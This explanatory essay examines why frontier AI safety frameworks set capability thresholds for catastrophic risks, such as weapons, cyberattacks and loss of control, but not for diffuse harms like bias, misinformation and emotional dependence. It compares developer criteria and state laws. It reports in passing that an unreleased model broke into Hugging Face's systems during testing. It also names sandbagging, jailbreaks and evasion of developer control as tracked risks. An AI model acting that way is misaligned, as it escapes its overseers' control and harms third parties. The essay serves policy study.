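# Why if-then capability thresholds fit catastrophic AI risks better than diffuse harms

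## If-then commitments, catastrophic risks and diffuse harms

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model has a dangerous capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model's release or further development until they are. The level of capability that triggers the safeguard requirement is called a capability threshold, or tripwire. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have built their policies for the most severe risks around such rules. A developer's published document setting out such a policy is called a frontier safety framework.

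These thresholds cover a few dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control or speed up AI research beyond people's ability to supervise it. They mostly leave out biased decisions, misinformation and users' emotional dependence on chatbots, which developers deal with in other ways, such as training, usage rules and monitoring after release.

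### Karnofsky's worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His running example is a future model that could replace a human expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise today, and very few of them would want to use it to kill. A model that advised as well as an expert would give the missing knowledge to anyone determined enough to seek it.

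That story is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm, and through whom. Karnofsky derives the tripwire from it: the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he specifies that the actor probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant experience, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. The tripwire therefore concerns what such a person could do with the model's help but not without it, a difference usually called uplift.

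If a model has this ability, two safeguards become compulsory. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined actor from getting the advice out of it. The developer must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Neither safeguard is enough alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found ways of getting around the refusals through dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Even if nobody could jailbreak a model, anyone with a copy of its weights could train the refusals away. The same risk suggests a further rule that nobody should publish the weights of a model past the tripwire, though Karnofsky treats this as an open question.

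A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy such a model or even keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

The ideal test of whether a model has reached the threshold is a controlled experiment. Researchers would recruit capable people with no relevant expertise, give them all basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, give only half of them access to the model, and count how many in each half managed to make the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use proxy evaluations, which are cheaper or safer tests that stand in for the dangerous task. Karnofsky ranks several by realism. Participants can attempt laboratory tasks that are about as hard as the real ones but involve a harmless substitute. A human expert can play the part of the future model over chat, which shows where in the process advice helps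 most. Testers can also ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the most common method when Karnofsky wrote.

The question sets are easier than the task that matters, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but doing well on them doesn't show that a model would make a good one. OpenAI draws the same distinction about its own tests in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Some of the tests can help rule a threshold out, but none of these alone can establish that a model has crossed it. However, a model that looks weak in testing may do much better with different prompts, extra training or more tools.

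Both problems are reasons for a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) creates this buffer with "alert thresholds", set to go off when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or move the alert. OpenAI gets a similar effect by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold because OpenAI cannot rule it out.

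OpenAI put the delay clause into practice in August 2026. After testing an unreleased model, Astra, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. The company slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

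That is roughly the sequence Karnofsky had described, with OpenAI judging each step. A less flattering case came the same summer, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that requires safeguards at a given level of ability depends on someone estimating that ability correctly.

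### What the form was meant to achieve

The main attraction of if-then commitments was political, because people who disagreed sharply in 2024 about whether dangerous AI was close could sign the same commitment without resolving their disagreement. Someone who expects the weapons-advice capability within a year can sign in the belief that serious safeguards will follow soon, while someone who thinks the capability will never come can sign expecting the commitment to require little more than some testing.

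A capability threshold also exempts models below it from strict safeguards. Strong security is expensive, and strict filters get in the way of legitimate users, including chemists and biologists. A rule that applied to every model would impose these burdens even where there was no matching danger.

The third aim was to get safeguards built in time. A company that expects to reach the tripwire in a certain number of years can work backwards from that date to plan the staff and security it will need. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next standard. He also hoped that testers would have a definite question to answer, that companies would compete on safeguards, and that regulators could later adopt the practices that had proved workable.

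Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he thought that nobody would ever fully rule out a tripwire capability. He also wrote that if-then commitments work best where prevention is feasible and matters more than response. Risks that "build up over many relatively smaller incidents" may be too hard to anticipate, and society may do better to notice them and react. Karnofsky makes this point in a few hedged sentences, without an extended argument, but it is an early statement of the view that capability thresholds are suited to catastrophic risks.

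### From the first policies to the frameworks of 2026

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described a method that still underlies Google DeepMind's framework. The method is to trace the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then find the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in them, which they called a Critical Capability Level. At the time, Dragan, King and Dafoe thought that existing models did not yet pose such risks.

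Later that May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the text in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model. The commitments did not require the thresholds to measure capability, but all three existing frameworks used capability thresholds, and companies that wrote theirs later could use those three as examples.

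According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven more companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026, and the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Legislation now influences company frameworks too. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, while keeping the older Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach.

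The three original frameworks have changed a good deal since:

- **Anthropic.** The newest version that Anthropic lists is 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Version 3.0, released in February under Karnofsky's lead, had dropped the earlier commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready.
- **Google DeepMind.** Version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found it still the newest in late September. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined field of automated AI research and misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.
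- **OpenAI.** In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at "Critical" must have them during development too. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The latest version of Google's framework adds Tracked Capability Levels below its critical levels. These extend the framework to risks that are significant but less than severe, with lighter safeguards. So far, Google has defined them only for weapons and misalignment. The framework's scope remains narrow in other respects, and Google leaves risks outside it to its general responsibility and safety practices.

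### Catastrophic risk and diffuse harm

Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm, usually counted in deaths or money, but developers and writers set very different thresholds for it. OpenAI includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, "arising from a single incident". Karnofsky sets no figure but offers the Covid-19 pandemic as one point of reference, citing estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. Even the lower estimate of deaths is more than 100,000 times OpenAI's threshold.

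The numerical test in OpenAI's definition depends on both the number of deaths and whether they occur in a single incident. If a model contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unconnected cases over a year, the total would pass 50 but the deaths would not meet the test.

Diffuse harm consists of many small or moderate effects spread over many people and a long time. Bias is the most familiar example. An employer's model for ranking job applications might score applicants from one ethnic group slightly below equally qualified applicants from another. Each person rejected as a result would lose one interview and have no way to tell why, but over a million applications the group would lose thousands of jobs.

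Misinformation can work the same way. A chatbot might exaggerate a vaccine's side effects to a small fraction of the people who ask about it, and some of them might then skip the vaccine. Emotional dependence can build up slowly in a single person, as when a lonely user spends more and more evenings with a companion chatbot and stops seeing friends. Diffuse harms can be enormous in total, and some individual cases can be grave.

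### Capability, propensity and outcome

A threshold can be based on capability, propensity or outcome. Capability is what a model can do when skilled testers try to get its best performance. Propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Outcome is what happens to people.

For an AI model that could advise people on making weapons, capability is the obvious basis for a threshold. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous questions offers little reassurance, because the people of concern will work hard to get around the refusals, and a threshold based on outcomes would not be triggered until after an attack. Capability is still only a proxy for the harm. Karnofsky accepts that strict controls on key materials could make such weapons infeasible to produce, however good the advice.

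In the hiring example, every useful model would cross a capability threshold for bias, because any model able to rank applications is able to rank them unfairly. The model's propensity for bias is more informative, and testers can measure it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. An employer or a regulator can also look at the outcome, meaning who gets hired, although that depends on the employer's decisions as well as the model's.

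A developer could set a limit on either measurement. For instance, it might promise that if the gap in scores between two groups passes a stated size, it will withdraw the model from hiring work until it has closed the gap. This would be an outcome threshold, a limit on an observed rate or effect that triggers action when a model passes it. It has the same if-then form as Karnofsky's commitment, but its condition measures a different quantity.

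Developers already sometimes look beyond capability. Google considers both capabilities and propensities when it identifies risks. It has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which is roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances. Google can accept a model that has this ability if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

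The thesis is that capability thresholds fit catastrophic risks better than diffuse harms because a catastrophe is severe, tends to begin with a distinct event, depends on an ability that testers can look for before release, and calls for safeguards that developers can prepare in advance. The counterclaim is that diffuse harms could have thresholds too, but developers have chosen not to build the evaluations and set the limits that thresholds require.

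## The criteria developers use to decide which risks get a threshold

By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all named capabilities that would trigger safeguards. That December, Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the companies had given little explanation of how they picked them. Meta published explicit criteria in February 2025, and OpenAI adopted a similar set that April. These criteria are the closest developers have come to a general explanation of why some risks get a threshold and others don't, though neither company wrote them as an argument about bias or misinformation.

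### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates capabilities that the company tracks from those it only researches. For a tracked capability, OpenAI runs tests before every release that the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for the point at which a model crosses the threshold. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI would make possible.
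- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities "that closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area would lead to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody can currently use existing tools to bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
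- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

Some of these definitions differ from what their names suggest. "Measurable" refers only to tests of capability. An accurate test of how often a model gives biased answers would not count, because it measures propensity. A risk can be "net new" without involving a new weapon. OpenAI's lower biological threshold covers helping people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical threats. Experts could already make these, so the new risk is that more people could. The last criterion requires only one of its two conditions, so a slow harm can meet it if nobody can repair the damage. The definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to come from one event, unlike the single-incident definition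 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

A capability that fails the criteria can still become a "Research Category" if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI then promises to develop threat models and tests for it, but sets no capability threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, presents the five criteria as a way to find capabilities that are "a priority for us to prepare in advance". This purpose affects how to interpret the criteria, because a harm could be serious without needing much advance preparation.

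### Meta's four criteria

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its list. Meta (2025) had four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The last two have almost the same wording in both documents, except that OpenAI added the 2021 baseline. Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, but gives no figure.

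Meta included a testing requirement in its "plausible" criterion instead of making measurability a separate one. The company had to be able to trace a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one threat scenario along it that testers could simulate. This requirement was looser than OpenAI's. Meta conceded that the science of evaluation could not yet quantify uplift definitively, and left the final judgment to senior staff advised by experts. Meta said it focused on a few outcomes so that it could work on the most urgent ones "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks".

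The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), keeps the four criteria. In it, Meta adds that some catastrophic harms may not meet all four because they "unfold gradually" or people can partly remedy them. Meta calls these harms serious but handles them outside the framework, through its other safety and integrity processes.

### Karnofsky's desiderata

Karnofsky's *Sketch* is older than both lists. He wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, as he did his primer on if-then commitments, while he was also privately encouraging companies to adopt them. He has since moved to Anthropic, where he led the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

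Karnofsky proposes five criteria that a tripwire should ideally meet. There should be a plausible threat model in which a widely deployed AI with the capability would add to the risks that society already faces. The safeguards should be difficult to provide, since a developer can apply easy ones as soon as a risk looks possible. Without those safeguards, the potential damage should be very high, with either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The tripwire should be described clearly enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. In one example, a model coaches an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge relatively soon.

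Much of this overlaps with OpenAI's list. Karnofsky's threat-model requirement roughly covers OpenAI's "plausible" and "net new" criteria, his damage figures correspond to "severe", and limit evals partly cover "measurable". However, OpenAI has no criterion for how difficult the safeguards are or how soon the capability might arrive, and Karnofsky does not require a harm to be instantaneous.

He addresses the speed of harm in his discussion of damage. The damage must be high even after society has reacted to the first models with the capability, and fraud is his example of a risk that may fail this test. If a model were very useful for committing fraud at scale, early cases might lead banks to spend more on detecting it, perhaps with the same kind of AI, and this would reduce the potential for fraud before losses grew too large. This test is more careful than asking whether a harm is instantaneous,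 because it depends on whether people can respond in time.

The example also helps explain the remark in his earlier Carnegie Endowment primer that society may do better to notice and react to risks that accumulate through many smaller incidents. Society can react to early incidents instead of anticipating the harm if someone notices them and has a reason to act. Banks notice fraud because it costs them money. A job applicant usually doesn't know that a biased model ranked them too low, and the employer sees little loss. The argument for reacting later is therefore weaker for bias than for fraud, even though both harms build up one case at a time.

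### What developers say about the harms they leave out

The companies explain the scope of their policies briefly, mostly by citing their priorities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers catastrophic risks in the plain sense of the word, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic adds that these are not the only risks it considers important. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, so it leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for what people may do with its models, and to its research on societal impacts. The policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's five criteria, though Anthropic must state its criteria for choosing threat models in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

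Version 3.1 of Google's framework also has no checklist. Google says early research pointed to four domains where significant or severe risks were most likely to arise, and it keeps looking for others. Other risks fall under its wider safety practices, which follow the company's AI Principles. Google DeepMind (2025) described the framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". Google treats slow harms differently from Meta. It cites the slower pace of harmful manipulation as a reason against very costly security, but it keeps an exploratory threshold for that risk.

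OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severity to give the worst risks attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. It studies emotional well-being and bias outside the Preparedness Framework, as part of its work on models' persuasive and relational capabilities. Meta also tests for some of the harms that its framework leaves out. According to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta checked its Muse Spark model against its policies on ideological balance before release and found it among the best models at avoiding ideological bias. In its safety testing generally, Meta counts how often attempts to expose weaknesses succeed and tries to make that number as low as possible. The announcement gives no figure at which Meta would hold a model back.

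The fullest account of the division comes from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the risks that suit such frameworks:

- The model adds risk beyond what similarly effective tools, such as search engines, already create.
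- The harm could be severe and large in scale, with economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- There is a credible pathway to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The impact could be instantaneous or irreversible.

All six members' frameworks cover at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behavior. Microsoft and Amazon also apply a version of the first feature. Microsoft considers how much uplift a model gives over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, and Amazon looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools.

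The Frontier Model Forum offers two reasons for separating extreme risks from other AI concerns. Extreme risks typically lack adequate warning signs, so developers may have no time to react once the harm begins. Governments in different countries also generally recognize them as risks, whereas "cultural factors might shape" how people see other kinds of AI risk. The Forum argues that this agreement makes extreme risks well suited to methods from safety engineering, such as defined thresholds and tests of whether safeguards work. The argument has some merit, because people agree that a nerve agent attack is a harm but disagree about when a hiring model is fair or a political answer is neutral, and a developer that sets a limit there has to take a side.

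None of these statements says that diffuse harms are impossible to measure. The Forum's point about culture comes closest, but it is about agreement on what counts as harm, and a company could choose a definition and measure against it precisely. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company appeared to be shifting its approach and might now treat persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory matter. This is his inference, though OpenAI did say that many of the challenges need solutions at a societal level.

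### Bias, misinformation and emotional dependence against the criteria

OpenAI's definitions are specific enough to apply to the three main diffuse harms. Read literally, they give the following results.

| Criterion | Biased decisions | Misinformation | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably passes: skewed scores cost people jobs and income | Probably passes: false health claims lead people to skip treatment | Uncertain: the route to harm on a severe scale is less clear |
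| Measurable | Fails on the wording: good tests exist, but of propensity | Fails on the wording: testers can count false answers, but that measures propensity | Fails more firmly: the harm depends on the user and develops over months |
| Severe | Uncertain: could pass on total cost | Uncertain: could pass on total deaths | Uncertain: a total is hard to estimate |
| Net new | Fails in kind, arguable on scale | Fails in kind, arguable on scale and cost | Fails weakly: a cheap companion that is always available is arguably new |
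| Instantaneous or irremediable | Fails firmly: slow, and a developer can correct the model | Fails fairly firmly: slow, though some victims may die before a correction | Fails fairly firmly: slow, though some individual harm is permanent |

Diffuse harms can pass the severity criterion because OpenAI's definition counts total harm, however widely it is spread. Suppose that biased models cost 10 million people $20,000 each in lost earnings. The total would be $200 billion, which is enough to pass. Or suppose that a chatbot with 500 million users gave false health advice that led to one extra death for every 100,000 of them. The resulting 5,000 deaths would also be enough. These figures are invented, and a real estimate would have to show that the model caused the losses.

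Risks that fail the measurability criterion do so mostly because of how it is worded. OpenAI could write a criterion that accepts tests of propensity. It already defines two of its Research Categories, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and undermining safeguards, as an "ability and propensity". Emotional dependence is harder to measure, because a test of the model's replies leaves out the user's circumstances and what happens between conversations.

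Whether a risk counts as "net new" depends on how strictly one reads the criterion's words about scale, actor and cost. Employers discriminated and people spread medical falsehoods long before 2021. But a single model that ranked applicants for thousands of employers could repeat one bias across a whole labor market, and a medical misinformation campaign that once needed many paid writers could run for a few dollars. A cyberattack that follows a familiar pattern passes the criterion for similar reasons.

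The choice of baseline also affects which risks count. If each developer compares its model with whatever is already on the market, several models can each add a little risk without any of them adding enough to count. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and it can happen as easily with weapons advice as with misinformation. OpenAI's definition guards against it by comparing the outcome with what people could do without frontier AI. In 2026, Meta similarly rewrote its criterion to exclude access to general-purpose AI from the baseline.

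Diffuse harms most clearly fail the remaining criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable." A developer that finds a biased pattern in its model can retrain the model and prevent most of the later harm, even if it can't restore the jobs people have already lost. After someone releases a contagious pathogen, changing the model does nothing to stop the outbreak. This difference is a reason to prepare for pathogens first, which is a narrower claim than the full list of five criteria seems to support. It also depends on the developer finding the biased pattern.

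### Why severity is not enough

An extremely severe risk can fail to get a capability threshold, as happened with nuclear weapons. OpenAI tracked them together with chemical and biological weapons in its first framework, but in April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into its Research Categories. It kept the safeguards that stop its models from helping with dangerous questions about building weapons, and it still tests how well the models refuse.

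OpenAI based the decision on the obstacles to building and studying nuclear weapons. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. Building one also requires fissile material and specialized equipment, which no chatbot can supply. Because of these requirements and the legal controls on information and equipment, OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The company planned to consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk.

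OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria nuclear risks fail. The secrecy is relevant to "measurable", because a company can't design a good test of knowledge it isn't allowed to see. The physical barriers are more relevant to "plausible" and "net new", because advice makes less difference to someone who can't get the materials. Severity was clearly not the problem, since OpenAI prioritized nuclear research over radiological research because it expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe.

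Google's 2026 framework, by contrast, keeps nuclear and radiological threats in the same domain as chemical and biological ones, even though Google faces the same secrecy and physics as OpenAI. The domain has a critical level and a lower tracked level, both based on how much a model helps people with low to medium resources in a set of reference scenarios. A government laboratory with the right clearances could also test things that OpenAI can't. Whether a risk, including a diffuse harm, is "measurable" therefore depends partly on who is measuring and how good a test they require.

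OpenAI also set no threshold for two other severe risks, long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It moved them into the Research Categories because its threat models were not mature enough to show clearly how the harm would happen.

### Did the criteria come from the purpose or from the list?

In its change log, OpenAI presents the criteria first and then says that it updated its tracked categories "accordingly". But it published the criteria and the updated categories on the same day, and it had been tracking categories of risk since its first framework in December 2023. The company may have worked out what thresholds are for and then sorted the risks, or it may have written criteria that suited the risks it already meant to keep.

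The criteria arguably follow from the purpose of thresholds, which is to decide which safeguards a developer must prepare before a dangerous model exists. A developer needs a plausible pathway to harm to know which safeguards to prepare, and a measurement to know when they are required. If people could already cause the same harm by other means, holding back the model achieves little. A small harm may not justify delaying the model, and if a harm is slow and reparable, the developer can wait to see whether it occurs. Applying the criteria also led a company to demote nuclear weapons, which most people would put near the top of any list of catastrophic risks. A company looking to justify its existing list would have had little reason to make that change. Karnofsky reached a similar set of requirements before either company published one.

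Karnofsky's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he started from much the same list. He organized his tripwires into four domains that covered nearly all the previous proposals, and he knew of no major effort outside them. Anthropic and Google chose many of the same risks without publishing a checklist, which suggests the list didn't depend on the criteria.

Developers apply the criteria flexibly to risks they want to include, which is the best evidence for the less flattering interpretation. Meta's 2026 framework lists large-scale financial loss from fraud, extortion and scams as a catastrophic outcome, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer slowly wins a victim's trust before taking their money. This harm accumulates victim by victim over months and resembles the example Karnofsky used to show how society might adapt in time. Similarly, OpenAI's lower cyber threshold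 partly covers an increase in the volume of existing kinds of attack. The total harm might be enormous in either case, but it doesn't have to happen all at once.

Loss of control over AI systems also fits the criteria imperfectly. Meta says that many of the resulting catastrophes, and their timing, may not be foreseeable, so it sets its thresholds on the failure of control mechanisms and assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, but describes its severe consequences as hard to predict. Anthropic, which has no formal measurability criterion, keeps a threshold for automated research even though it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These decisions may all be sensible, since a risk of permanently losing control could deserve a rough threshold more than a minor risk deserves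 an exact one. But they show that developers accept uncertainty about pathways and measurements when they think the stakes are high enough.

Developers have applied the criteria less flexibly to diffuse harms. OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category, saying it did not fit the criteria but not which one it failed. However, its 2026 framework for regulators includes a risk tier for harmful manipulation.

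The purpose probably explains the general form of the criteria, since a rule about preparing in advance needs something like "net new" and "too late to fix". It doesn't explain every decision about what counts, and the developers' existing priorities seem to have strongly influenced the rest. Even a strict application of the criteria would show only that a developer can wait for evidence of a diffuse harm before acting. The developer could still decide beforehand how much evidence would make it act. Meta, for example, could set a maximum rate of ideologically biased answers for its next model without claiming that such answers are catastrophic.

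## Sudden events and gradual accumulation

The usual case for limiting thresholds to catastrophic risks has two premises. The first is that catastrophic harm becomes possible when a model gains some ability, whereas diffuse harm has no such starting point. This is mostly true, though the boundary is less sharp than the word "threshold" implies. The second is that only single large events are severe. This is false because many small harms can add up to a large one, yet lawmakers in California and New York have written something close to this premise into law.

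### Harm that depends on a capability

Google defines each of its Critical Capability Levels as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths. A model that lacks any one of those capabilities can't enable severe harm by that path, however many people use it. Google can therefore accept the risk from a model below all of these levels without first estimating how many users it will have.

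Harm of this kind can rise steeply with ability because an attacker has to succeed at several things in a row. In its biological tests, OpenAI divides making a weapon into five stages, from the initial idea to release. Suppose, as a simplification, that an attacker using a model has the same chance of success at each stage and that the stages are independent. With a 30 percent chance at each stage, the whole attempt succeeds about once in 400 tries. Doubling that chance to 60 percent makes success 32 times as likely, or about once in 13 tries, and at 90 percent the attempt succeeds more than half the time. These numbers are invented and real stages differ in difficulty, but a fairly modest gain in ability can generally turn a nearly hopeless project of this kind into a realistic one.

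Even so, the risk rises steeply without jumping from nothing to something at any one point. Under OpenAI's definitions, a "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and only a "Critical" one creates a qualitatively new threat "with no ready precedent". The High threshold therefore marks the point where OpenAI thinks the extra risk has become too large, and someone else could reasonably put it higher or lower.

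A dangerous capability makes an attack feasible, but harm follows only if someone wants to use the capability, gets access to the model and obtains the materials. A developer that tests before release can learn that an attack is about to become feasible. Diffuse harms rarely have an identifiable point at which they become possible.

### Harm that grows with use

A simple formula gives a first estimate of a diffuse harm:

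total harm = number of users × share of users harmed × harm per case

If a chatbot has one billion users and causes 0.1 percent of them to lose $500 each, one million people lose a total of $500 million. Harm on this scale doesn't require an advanced model. A crude program for ranking job applications can disadvantage one group just as a sophisticated one can, and it will do more damage if more employers use it.

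A better model can harm a smaller share of its users but more people in total, because more people use it. Suppose a new version halves the share of users harmed, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, but is so useful that the number of users rises from one billion to four billion. The number of people harmed then doubles from one million to two million, but a developer that tests only the rate will see an improvement.

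Capability also matters for some diffuse harms. A companion chatbot with a few dozen scripted replies would bore most people within minutes, but one that converses fluently and remembers details of a user's life can keep a lonely person talking for months. Emotional dependence may therefore have had something like a capability threshold, which models crossed before anyone thought to set one.

Anyone who sets a limit on the rate of harm also has to specify whether the rate is per user or per conversation. If one conversation in a thousand does harm and each user has 100 conversations in a year, about 9.5 percent of users will be harmed at least once, assuming the conversations are independent. Among a billion users, that is 95 million people, compared with one million if the rate were 0.1 percent per user.

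Many small harms can add up to a risk as severe as a single large event, if severity is measured by expected harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists this measure, the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its consequences, as one of four common meanings of "risk". An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten million people would kill 10,000 people a year on average. A chatbot with a billion users would cause as many deaths if its health advice killed one user in every 100,000 each year.

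There are still good reasons to treat them differently. Roughly 800 of the chatbot's victims die each month, so someone who noticed the pattern early could prevent most of the deaths. The attack would probably come without smaller disasters beforehand to learn from. Ten million deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths. But these reasons concern warning and recovery, and the advantage of early warning disappears if nobody counts the deaths. A cancer patient who refuses treatment on a chatbot's advice and dies a year later will usually appear in the statistics only as a cancer death.

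Multiplying users by rate by harm also assumes that each case is separate. The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) disputes this. It defines accumulative risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. For example, someone who gets a false medical claim from a chatbot may repeat it online, where other people and later models pick it up. The formula would then understate the harm, because each case makes others more likely.

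The paper also points out that a specific catastrophe draws more attention because people can easily picture it, while harm from everyday use may never include a single event that clearly violates a requirement. It concludes that "lower visibility does not establish lower significance". That is correct, but it doesn't show that the less visible harms are highly significant, and the paper describes its routes to accumulated harm only as plausible.

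### The single incident in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the clearest example of a law based on sudden events. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute substantially to either of two outcomes "arising from a single incident". One is the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and the other is property damage or loss above $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

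- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The 50 people can be dead or seriously injured. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions only fatalities.

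SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The act imposes no such duty for harms outside its definition of catastrophic risk. The legislators noted in their findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. They appear to have adopted the industry's division of risks along with its method.

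New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally covered "critical harm", meaning an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, but adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

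Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG, which also warned that the federal government might challenge or override some state AI laws. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress proposed to override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

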